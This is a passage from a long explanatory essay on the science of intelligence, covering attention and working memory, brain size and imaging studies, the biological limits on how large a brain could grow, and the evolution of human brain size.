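Psychologists disagree about which of these is basic and explains the others, and each has had its supporters. Arthur Jensen favoured the speed account, in which a quick mind finishes a step of reasoning before the results of earlier steps fade. In the capacity account, people differ in how many items they can hold in mind at once, and a hard matrix puzzle requires them to remember several rules. The American psychologist Randall Engle thinks control of attention matters more than storage. The sums in the task with sums and letters are a distraction, and people who can remember the letters despite them can also keep track of a line of reasoning.

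People's slowest reaction times correlate more strongly with intelligence than their fastest ones. Lapses in attention could explain this, but so could a lower drift rate, which lengthens slow responses much more than fast ones even in someone who never has a lapse.

Attention is also hard to measure. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they take longer when the two conflict, as when the word "red" is in blue ink. The usual score is the difference between the times for matching and conflicting words. If each time has a reliability of 0.9 and the two correlate at 0.8, the difference has a reliability of only (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. In 2019 Alodie Rey-Mermet and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring accuracy instead. Their measures were reliable, but scores on the tasks had too little in common to form a single factor and were unrelated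 to working memory and fluid intelligence. In 2021, however, Christopher Draheim and colleagues tested 396 people on new and modified tasks that also avoided differences in time, and found that attention control accounted for the whole relationship between working memory and fluid intelligence.

Draheim's study is the best evidence for Engle's view, but it conflicts with Rey-Mermet's study and relies on correlations measured at a single point in time. If one factor is a purer measure of g than another, it will seem to explain the other's correlations whatever the causes. Draheim's result also fits process overlap theory.

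A 2018 experiment gave little support to the idea that people score higher on intelligence tests because they process information faster. Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues gave people nicotine, which made them process information faster but did not improve their scores on an intelligence test. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest gain.

### Training working memory

If working memory limits reasoning, training it should improve reasoning. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that it did. About 35 adults practised a task called dual n-back for up to 19 days. They saw squares and heard letters at the same time, and had to indicate when either matched the one a set number of steps earlier. They improved on matrix puzzles more than a comparison group did, and those who trained for longer gained more. However, the comparison group had no task to practise, so the trained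 group may have improved more because they expected to do better or tried harder.

In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of searching for shapes on a screen. Both groups got much better at the task they practised, but neither improved on the intelligence tests. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 145 comparisons. Working-memory training improved scores on other working-memory tasks, but it produced no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with control groups that had also practised something.

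This is strong evidence against buying a training programme to raise one's IQ, but weaker evidence against working memory as a cause of intelligence, because the training may hardly have changed working memory. In a 2017 meta-analysis by Anna Soveri and colleagues, n-back training raised scores on new versions of n-back by about 0.6 standard deviations but on other working-memory tasks by only about 0.2. People seem to have learned mostly how to do n-back. If working memory rose by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of working memory adds 0.7 to reasoning, the expected gain in reasoning is 0.14 standard deviations. A trial would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and most had a few dozen.

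One larger trial, of 572 German first-graders, did find wide transfer. Eva Berger and colleagues gave some of the children five weeks of working-memory training during ordinary lessons. The trained children's scores on Raven's matrices, geometry and reading improved, mostly over the year after the training, and about three years later they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter an academic secondary school. Mutualism predicts such a delay. But in an Australian trial of 452 children with poor working memory, Gehan Roberts and colleagues found no benefit for reading, spelling or maths after two years, so the German result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

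### Brain volume

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) lets researchers measure the volume of a living brain. In 1991, an early MRI study found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in 20 men. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples, totalling more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24. It also repeated the analysis in hundreds of defensible ways, varying which studies to include and how to correct them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. Estimates have fallen over the years, and selective reporting seems to have inflated them somewhat.

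A single large sample avoids selective reporting. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used data from 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 and found a correlation of 0.28 between brain volume and g, estimated from four tests. Earlier studies of the same database used the 13-question reasoning test and found correlations of 0.18 and 0.19. Measurement error explains most of the gap, because that test has a reliability of 0.61, which would make a true correlation of 0.24 appear as 0.19.

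At a correlation of 0.25, brain volume explains about 6% (0.25²) of the variance in intelligence. People whose brains are two standard deviations larger than average would have an average IQ of 107.5, and many people with small brains would score above that average.

Comparing men and women shows that volume can't be the only feature of the brain that affects IQ. Men's brains are larger by about 1.4 standard deviations. If volume had the same effect between the sexes as within them, men would average about 6 IQ points more than women (1.4 × 0.28 × 15). The actual difference is very small or zero. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

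### Whether a larger brain raises scores

Within families, the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher on IQ tests. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports within-family correlations with IQ of 0.18 for brain volume in a sample of 1,022 people and 0.19 for head circumference in another of 2,698, both corrected for measurement error. Across the population, brain size and IQ could correlate without either affecting the other, if prosperous families feed and educate their children better or if people with large heads tend to marry people with high IQs (assortative mating). Neither explanation would make the sibling with the larger brain score higher. However, the within-family correlations are somewhat lower than the correlation in the population, so something that families share may produce part of the link.

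An illness or a difficult birth could still affect one sibling's brain and test scores separately. Genetic variants offer another check. If brain size affects intelligence, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, but many variants that raise IQ should not enlarge the brain. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, describe a study that found this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction as volume, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million. Of 243 variants linked to IQ, only 62% affected brain volume in the same direction as IQ.

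The pattern has weakened as larger studies have found more genetic variants linked to brain size. Lee and Morris therefore suspect that brain volume is a proxy for something more specific, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. A bigger brain, or something that usually comes with one, probably raises scores a little.

### Where in the brain

In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. In this theory, areas at the back and sides of the brain process what a person sees and hears. The parietal cortex, towards the top and back, works out how the pieces relate, and the frontal cortex tests possible answers. Long nerve fibres connect these areas. The evidence was weak because no single area appeared in more than 60% of the studies.

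Much larger studies partly support the theory. *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations with neurobiological cortical profiles* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 300,000 points on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in 38,379 people. The correlation between g and local volume ranged from about zero to 0.17. The higher values were in frontal, parietal and temporal areas on the sides of the brain, much as Jung and Haier had proposed. The correlation with thickness was less consistent, and in a few regions, including the front of the cingulate cortex, people with higher g tended to have a thinner cortex. Maps from the three groups of participants correlated with one another at between 0.17 and 0.58, so the finer details are uncertain.

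Cox and colleagues found that g correlated at 0.25 with the volume of the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain that the original theory left out. For most parietal areas the correlation was only 0.07 to 0.10, though the study's brain atlas assigns some parietal tissue to a neighbouring region.

The fibres connecting these regions form the brain's white matter. Water diffuses more easily along a fibre than across it, so a scanner can trace the main bundles. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) maps 818 connections among 85 regions, using scans of 38,824 people. Between 40% and 53% of the connections were related to g, depending on how a connection was measured, and these were spread over the whole brain.

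Buchanan and colleagues then tested whether a score based on all 818 connections could predict g in 18,642 people they had set aside. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.26. The best predictor was the number of fibre paths that the software traced between regions, but this number correlated at 0.80 with total brain volume. When they adjusted it for the volume of each region, the average link between a region's connections and g fell from 0.10 to 0.03. Much of the link between the number of fibre paths and g may therefore reflect brain size. The other two measures, which reflect the condition of the fibres, are nearly independent of brain size, and scores based on them correlated with g at 0.13 to 0.18.

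### Evidence from brain damage

A correlation between a region's size and g doesn't show that reasoning depends on that region. Studies of people with brain damage give more direct evidence. The British neuroscientist John Duncan noticed that much the same frontal and parietal areas become active in almost any demanding task, whether it involves words, numbers or shapes. He calls them the multiple-demand network.

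In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to different parts of the brain. They estimated each patient's earlier ability from vocabulary or reading, which usually survives such damage, and compared it with the patient's current score on a test of fluid intelligence. Patients with more damage inside the network had lost more ability, while the amount of damage elsewhere made little difference. A later analysis found that damage to the language areas reduced patients' ability to produce words but not their fluid intelligence.

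This is good evidence that fluid reasoning depends on a particular set of areas and not just on the total amount of healthy brain. It fits Engle's view and process overlap theory, since these areas seem to control attention in many kinds of task. But strokes and tumours don't occur in random places, and they often also cut the fibres beneath the damaged area. An area can also be essential for reasoning, as oxygen is, without causing the ordinary differences between healthy people.

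### Why small imaging studies misled

Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, and the typical imaging study has had about 25 participants. That is far too few to explain why people differ, though it can be enough to find which brain areas become active during a task, because each person serves as their own comparison.

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, calculated about 11 million correlations between single brain measures and either cognitive ability or mental health in 3,928 American children. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in new participants was 0.16. When they drew groups of 25 people from the data to imitate ordinary studies, a correlation could differ from the true value by as much as 0.52 in either direction.

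Selective publication makes this worse. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.16, most studies of that size will find no significant result and may never be published, while those that do find one will report a correlation at least two and a half times the true value. A study that checks thousands of brain areas will also find some large correlations by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16 requires about 300 people if the study tests only that correlation. For a correlation of 0.06, it requires about 2,200 people, or 9,500 if the study also corrects for all the other correlations it tests.

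Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, reply that results from models combining many brain measures can replicate in much smaller samples than single correlations can. Recruiting people who vary more widely also reduces the sample size needed, because range restriction weakens correlations.

Larger samples have not supported the idea that intelligent people have more efficient brain networks. Researchers can treat regions as connected if their activity rises and falls together while a person rests in the scanner. A network has high global efficiency if few steps separate any two regions. A 2009 study of 19 people reported that those with higher IQs had shorter paths between regions. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*,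 tested the idea in four datasets with more than 2,000 people in total. In all four, g was unrelated to global efficiency and to a measure of how well a network combines tight local clusters with long-distance links. Local clustering correlated with g in two of the four. The researchers found no individual region whose efficiency was consistently related to g across the datasets.

In Buchanan's study, efficiency calculated from the physical fibres correlated with g, at least when the researchers counted fibre paths. That count depends heavily on brain volume, so the correlation only weakly supports the idea that efficiency itself matters.

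### How much brain scans predict

Combining several brain measures should predict g better than volume alone. *Beyond a bigger brain* tested this in Scots aged 73. Volume alone explained about 12% of the variance in g, and adding measures of tissue type, white-matter condition and visible signs of ageing raised this to as much as 21%. In UK Biobank, Cox and colleagues found that five such measures explained 13.6% in people over 63 but only 5.4% in younger people. The 5.4% is suspiciously low, because total volume alone explained 8.2% in the same younger group, and the five measures include grey and white matter, which make up nearly all of that volume. Still, it would make sense for scans to predict more in old age, when they also pick up damage that varies from person to person.

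Figures like these can be too high when researchers fit and test a model on the same people. In *Multimodal MRI marker of cognition explains the association between cognition and mental health*, Buianova, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) avoided this by predicting g in people whose data they had not used to fit their models. They used 72 sets of brain measures from three kinds of scan.

| Scan | Variance in g predicted |
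|---|---|
| White-matter diffusion | 7.3% |
| Brain structure | 9.5% |
| Activity at rest | 10.5% |
| All three | 15.9% |

The separate figures add up to 27%, so the scans largely measure the same differences. Longer cognitive tests would probably raise the total, and so might scans taken while people do a working-memory task, which predict ability relatively well. For now, the best combination correlates with g at 0.40. Knowing all 72 sets of measures for one person would reduce the standard deviation of their likely IQ scores from 15 points to about 13.8, compared with about 6 if their result on an earlier edition of the same IQ test were known.

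## Calculating what energy, wiring and anatomy allow a brain

Brain size explains only a little of why one person scores higher than another, but it may matter more for how capable humans could become as a species. A larger brain needs more food and longer connections and produces more heat, and a mother has to nourish it and give birth to it. Simple arithmetic gives rough estimates of most of these burdens and helps show which would stop a brain from growing and which would only make growth harder.

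### Energy per neuron

The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. A human brain turns out to have about 86 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the glucose that the brains of six species use by their numbers of neurons. The cost per neuron varied by only about 40%, and averaged 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. For a human brain that makes 516 kilocalories a day. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the brain's power is

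516 × 4,184 / 86,400 = 25 watts

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons | Predicted use (kcal/day) | Measured glucose use (kcal/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rat | 1.8 g | 200 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 38 | 33 |
| Baboon | 149 g | 11 billion | 66 | 68 |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 516 | 485 |

The measured human figure is equivalent to 23.5 watts. The average came from these same animals, so the match is not an independent test. Measured oxygen use gives a lower figure, 18 to 19 watts, partly because the brain doesn't burn all the glucose it takes up. The usual textbook figure is 20 watts.

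Doubling the number of neurons would require another 516 kilocalories a day. Someone who now eats 2,500 kilocalories a day would need a fifth more food, and the brain's share of the body's energy use would rise from 21% to 34%.

This assumes the new neurons are divided among brain regions in the usual proportions. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but uses only 10% of its energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. The cortex has about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60% of the energy. Doubling only the cortex's 16 billion neurons would therefore require about 250 more kilocalories a day.

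### Rodents, primates and elephants

A heavier brain doesn't always have more neurons. The capybara (a giant rodent) and the owl monkey each have about 1.5 billion, but the capybara's brain is nearly five times as heavy. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains grow, while in primates most of them stay small. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that the volume of the cortex is proportional to its number of neurons raised to the power of 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates. A cortex with ten times as many neurons would therefore be about 45 times as large in a rodent and about 9 times as large in a primate.

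Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* claims that a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. The original version of the article, *The Limits of Intelligence*, gave the same weight for 100 billion neurons, so the weight for 86 billion is probably closer to 35 kilograms. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, humans have roughly as many neurons as any primate with a human-sized brain would.

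An elephant has about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but 97% of them are in its cerebellum. Its cortex has only about 6 billion, fewer than a person's, which fits the idea that neurons in the cortex matter most for intelligence. Pilot whales fit it less well, since *Brain Efficiency*, a long forum essay, gives them about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, roughly twice the human number. Either pilot whales are much more intelligent than people have realized, or other features matter too, such as how densely neurons are packed and how fast they communicate.

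### Hours of feeding

A wild ape can't easily eat a fifth more, because great apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding food. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated how long primates must feed each day to support a body and brain of a given size. The calories an animal gets per hour of feeding rise with its body mass to the power of 0.526, while the calories its body needs rise with mass to the power of 0.75. Feeding time must therefore rise with mass to the power of 0.224, so an animal twice as heavy must feed 17% longer, even without extra neurons. A person of 70 kilograms with 86 billion neurons would need to feed for more than nine hours a day on an ape's diet.

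Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, object that the 0.526 comes from ten primate species that live mostly on plants, whereas human ancestors who ate meat could have collected calories much faster. They calculate that a 70-kilogram body needs about 2,455 kilocalories a day without its brain, and that the brain adds 516. Collecting the total takes 12 hours at 250 kilocalories an hour, 6 hours at 500 and 4 hours at 750. At 500 kilocalories an hour, doubling the neurons would add one hour of food collection a day.

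Cornélio and colleagues also calculate that a gorilla that slimmed from 110 kilograms to 100 could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion. But they assume the lighter gorilla would find food just as fast. If it found food more slowly, as in the original model, it could support only about 43 billion. The calculated feeding hours therefore depend heavily on assumptions about diet. Researchers dispute how human ancestors obtained the extra calories, but feeding time is no obstacle for people who can buy food.

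### Why thick axons are fast

A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon, as brief electrical pulses. Current flows ahead inside the fibre, leaks out through the membrane and triggers a new pulse a little further on. A fibre twice as wide has four times the cross-section, so its internal resistance is a quarter of what it was. But it also has twice as much membrane, which halves the resistance to leaks. The distance the current reaches is proportional to the square root of the membrane resistance divided by the internal resistance:

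√(½ ÷ ¼) = √2

The membrane takes equally long to charge at any width, so the speed also rises by a factor of √2, or about 40%.

Many axons have a fatty covering called myelin, with gaps at regular intervals. The pulse jumps from one gap to the next. In a fibre twice as wide the gaps are about twice as far apart, yet each jump takes about the same time, so the speed doubles. (*The Limits of Intelligence* gives the 40% figure for axons in general, but it applies only to those without myelin.)

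The space an axon takes up rises with the square of its width. To carry signals twice as fast, an axon with myelin must be twice as wide and take up four times the space, while one without myelin must be four times as wide and take up sixteen times the space.

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, use typical signal speeds of 1 metre per second in axons without myelin and 10 in axons with it, so a signal takes 100 or 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Passing a signal from one neuron to the next takes only one or two milliseconds. Wang (2004), in *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains*, reports that the fastest axons cross a mammal's brain in 2 to 5 milliseconds, while the slowest can take about a second. Large brains have a few giant axons that keep the fastest crossing time short. Wang estimates that at most 5% of axons are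 adapted for extreme speed; the rest save space or energy.

If a brain doubled in volume, it would be 26% wider, and a signal that took 10 milliseconds to cross it would take nearly 13. Each myelinated axon would be 26% longer and would have to be 26% thicker to cancel the delay, so its volume would double. If the number of axons also doubled, the wiring would take up four times the space.

### White matter grows faster than grey

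Brains don't expand their wiring that much, so some connections slow down or disappear. Grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies and local connections, and white matter contains the long myelinated axons. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found that across mammals, white matter volume rises as grey matter volume to the power of 1.23. A mammal with twice as much grey matter as another therefore typically has 2^1.23, or about 2.3, times as much white matter.

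Zhang and Sejnowski explained the exponent with geometry. They assumed that every patch of cortex sends out the same bundle of long fibres, whatever the brain's size. The number of fibres is then proportional to the area of the cortex, and their length to the width of the brain, which rises with the cube root of volume. If the cortex had the same thickness in every species, its area would be proportional to its volume, and the exponent would be 1 + 1/3. The cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains, which lowers the exponent by 0.10.

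In the talk, Wang disputes this explanation because thicker axons also add volume, and gives an exponent of 1.32. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*, a study of 18 monkeys, apes and humans, found an exponent of 1.18, with a plausible range of 1.06 to 1.30. Across all these exponents, doubling the grey matter would multiply the white matter by 2.1 to 2.5, so the conclusion hardly depends on which one is right.

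Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts the grey matter of the cortex at about 50% of the human brain and white matter at 35%. If the grey matter in a brain of 100 units doubled from 50 to 100, the white matter would grow from 35 to 82, but its share of their combined total would rise only from 41% to 45%.

Neurons form local groups with fewer long connections between them. This keeps the overhead far lower than if every part of the brain connected directly to every other, because the number of connections would then roughly quadruple each time the number of parts doubled. Hofman estimates that each group in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others. A signal can then reach about a million groups in two steps (1,000 × 1,000), so the average path between groups is about two steps.

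### Noise and heat

Smaller neurons with thinner axons would save space, but axons are already close to their minimum width. An axon produces pulses using ion channels, proteins that open and close to let charged particles through its membrane. Heat makes these channels open at random. One stray opening makes no difference in a thick axon, but it can set off a false pulse in a very thin one. The British neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. According to Scientific American, the thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire about six false pulses a second, and would fire more than 100 if they were slightly thinner. Stiffer channels would be less noisy but would use more energy. Of all the limits on brains, this one is the closest to absolute, though it restricts how tightly a brain can pack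 its neurons and not how many it can have.

Heat is a much weaker limit, because blood carries it away. About 0.75 litres of blood flow through the brain every minute, and 25 watts warms that much blood by only half a degree. Doubling both the heat and the blood flow would leave the temperature unchanged. Cochrane and colleagues, who put the brain's power at 50 watts, still found that heat alone would not limit a brain until it was at least ten times as wide. Blood vessels are a tighter constraint. They fill about 7% of the brain, and that share doubles each time the brain's width doubles, so they would fill half the brain after about three doublings.

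Very thin fibres could also overheat, because sodium builds up inside them and pumping it out takes energy. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, calculated that real fibres are on average at least ten times as thick as the width at which overheating would matter.

### The birth canal and the mother's energy

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged the long-held view among anthropologists that human mothers have to give birth while the baby's brain is still small because a wider pelvis would make walking inefficient. A newborn human's brain is about 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% for a chimpanzee. To deliver a human baby whose brain had reached 40%, the pelvic opening would need to be about 3 centimetres wider. That is within the range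 among women today, and women with wide hips walk as efficiently as others.

Dunsworth and colleagues argued that the mother's energy runs out first. People can't burn much more than twice their resting energy for months, and mothers are close to that limit by late pregnancy. The demand keeps growing after birth, since the brain takes about 65% of a newborn's resting energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* finds good support in apes and humans for the idea that a mother's energy supply limits her offspring's brain. The pelvis may still matter, because difficult births killed many mothers and babies before modern medicine.

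The limits set by the pelvis and by energy don't apply directly to adult brains, because most of the brain's growth happens after birth. A species could have larger adult brains if they grew for longer, but its childhood would also be longer. Caesarean sections also remove the pelvic limit, and plentiful food eases the energy limit.

### Ten bits per second

A brain with more neurons would not necessarily think faster. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so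 its order contains about 226 bits. A memory champion learned one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Their estimates for different tasks range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so the figure of 10 is only an order of magnitude.

The senses take in far more. Each eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each can transmit about 270 bits per second. Together, the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times as much as the typist produces.

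Some of this gap comes from how Zheng and Meister define information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they count only choices that affect the outcome of a task, so hitting a key harder adds no information. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

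The rate also doesn't measure how good the choices are. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, whether the move is good or bad. The limit therefore applies to how fast people can take in and act on information, not to how well they reason.

Zheng and Meister don't know what causes the limit. They think the main puzzle is why people follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although examining hundreds at once would be a large advantage. People may think this way because the first brains evolved to steer a body that could be in only one place.

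A lack of storage is unlikely to be the cause. Someone who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, can store up to 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much.

### Whether human brains are near a limit

Cochrane and colleagues argued in 1995 that the human brain is at or near the limit of intelligence for anything made of neurons. They defined intelligence as how much stored memory a brain can compare with new information in a given time. In their model, a brain with few connections is small but needs many steps to reach each memory. A brain with a direct connection between every pair of synapses needs only one step, but it would be 100 metres wide and a signal would take 10 seconds to cross it. The model's best compromise between size and number of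 steps has close to the same number of connections as the human brain.

In the same model, performance peaks at about twice the present brain volume, and humans perform 20% to 30% below that peak. This fits poorly with calling humans the pinnacle, though the model does show diminishing returns. If every axon were twice as thick, signals would travel twice as fast, but the brain would be about 59% wider, so crossing it would take only 21% less time. The result also depends on the model's definition of intelligence, which leaves out how well a brain organises what it knows.

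Hofman likewise writes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, yet he puts the best brain size at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present one. He extended the growth curves for grey and white matter in monkeys, apes and humans to larger brains. Beyond 3,500 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring start to crowd out the rest of the brain. But no primate has a brain anywhere near that size, and the estimate depends heavily on the exact shape of the curves. Hofman gives the exponent for white matter as 1.241, give or take 0.02. Changing it by that margin, with the curve held fixed at the size of a monkey's brain (100 cubic centimetres), moves the best size to anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,400 cubic centimetres.

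The science writer Douglas Fox made the case for a general audience in *The Limits of Intelligence*. Some of his evidence came from small studies linking IQ to efficient brain networks, which larger samples have not supported. The limit on how thin axons can be is better established, but Laughlin, who helped calculate it, told Fox that he expects diminishing returns and doubts there is a hard limit on what brains can do.

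The figures in this section give a rough budget for a human brain with twice as many neurons:

| | Present brain | Twice the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 25 watts | 50 watts |
| Foraging at 500 kcal an hour | 5.9 hours a day | 7.0 hours a day |
| White matter per 100 units of grey | 70 | 82 |
| Time to cross at 10 metres per second | 10 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |
| Share of volume taken by blood vessels | 7% | 9% |

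None of these drawbacks looks prohibitive for people with enough food, but nobody knows how much a doubling would improve reasoning. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average, so there is no sign that humans have passed the best size. The same drawbacks could still have kept brains from growing larger in human ancestors, because natural selection favours a larger brain only while it increases the number of surviving children.

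These limits all apply to brains made of neurons, but physics sets a much looser limit on computation in general. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that 20 watts could power up to 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Neurons use far more energy than this minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a measurement in blowflies of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, which is about 17 million times the minimum.

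That comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because at the theoretical minimum a signal would be wrong half the time. *Brain Efficiency* argues that, given the need to send reliable signals along wires, the brain uses at most about ten times the least energy possible for its size. The essay's estimates are rough, and they take the brain's size and layout as given. The essay also estimates that a device with the same computing power could be 10 to 100 times smaller if its builders could cool it. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while signals in electronic wires travel at about half the speed of light, more than a million times faster. Even if evolution could hardly improve on the human brain, other hardware would not face the same limits.

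## Explaining why human brains grew and what culture adds

A larger brain uses so much energy that natural selection rarely favours one, yet brains tripled in size in human ancestors. The main explanations are that larger brains helped people to live in complicated groups, find better food or learn from one another. Learning from others makes it harder to say how intelligent a single human is, because people use a great deal of knowledge they could never have worked out alone.

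### The fossil record

Brains don't fossilise, but researchers can measure the space inside a skull. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give these averages:

| Species | Approximate date | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
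| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million years ago | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 50,000–12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Chimpanzee brains average 405 ml. From *Australopithecus afarensis* to Ice Age humans, brain volume grew by about 1,050 ml in some 120,000 generations, or less than 0.01 ml per generation.

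Brains did not grow in every branch of the human family. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of about 500 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 ml but could make sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

According to the table, human brains have shrunk by 11% since the Ice Age. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that language and symbolic thought need less brain tissue than older ways of thinking. But the size of the drop is uncertain because the sample has only 29 ancient skulls, and a 2022 reanalysis by Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski found no clear decline.

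Researchers also disagree about how brains grew. Tattersall and colleagues think most of the growth happened when new species appeared, which would point to competition between species. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analysed 285 fossils and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later ones. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, body weights and family trees. Their evidence is stronger, but it depends on sorting the fossils into the right species. If researchers put two species under one name, the replacement of one by the other looks like growth within a species.

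### Comparing primates

Researchers usually test an explanation by checking whether it predicts brain size across living species. They have to correct for shared ancestry, because ten species of leaf-eating monkey that inherited both their diet and their small brains from one ancestor would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The usual correction assumes that brain size drifts at random along the family tree. In a tree that goes back 73 million years, two species that split 10 million years ago share 63/73 of their history, so their deviations from the general trend should correlate at about 0.86.

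The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that large brains evolved to manage relationships in large groups, an idea known as the social brain hypothesis. In 1992 he compared 38 primate genera and found that those with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, lived in larger groups. From this relationship, he predicted a human group size of about 150. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the extrapolation in 2021, one of their methods gave a 95% range of 4 to 520, which makes the famous estimate of 150 too uncertain to be of much use.

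In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham analysed more than 140 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25% larger than leaf-eaters of the same body size, while group size and mating system made no difference. DeCasien explains in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may take more intelligence. Fruit also supplies more energy than leaves do, which helps to fuel the brain.

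Dunbar replied in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big* that diet only limits brain size, while social life drives it up. Dunbar (2026) argues in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* that primates formed larger groups to defend against predators, and needed more fruit to feed the brains those groups required. The dispute comes partly from how brain size is measured. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* and found that social life correlates with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body.

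The correction for ancestry matters too. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, point out that the usual method assumes a species adapts instantly to a new diet. In their model, brain size moves gradually towards the best size for the species' way of life:

change in brain size = −α × (present size − best size) + random drift + effect of any change in body size

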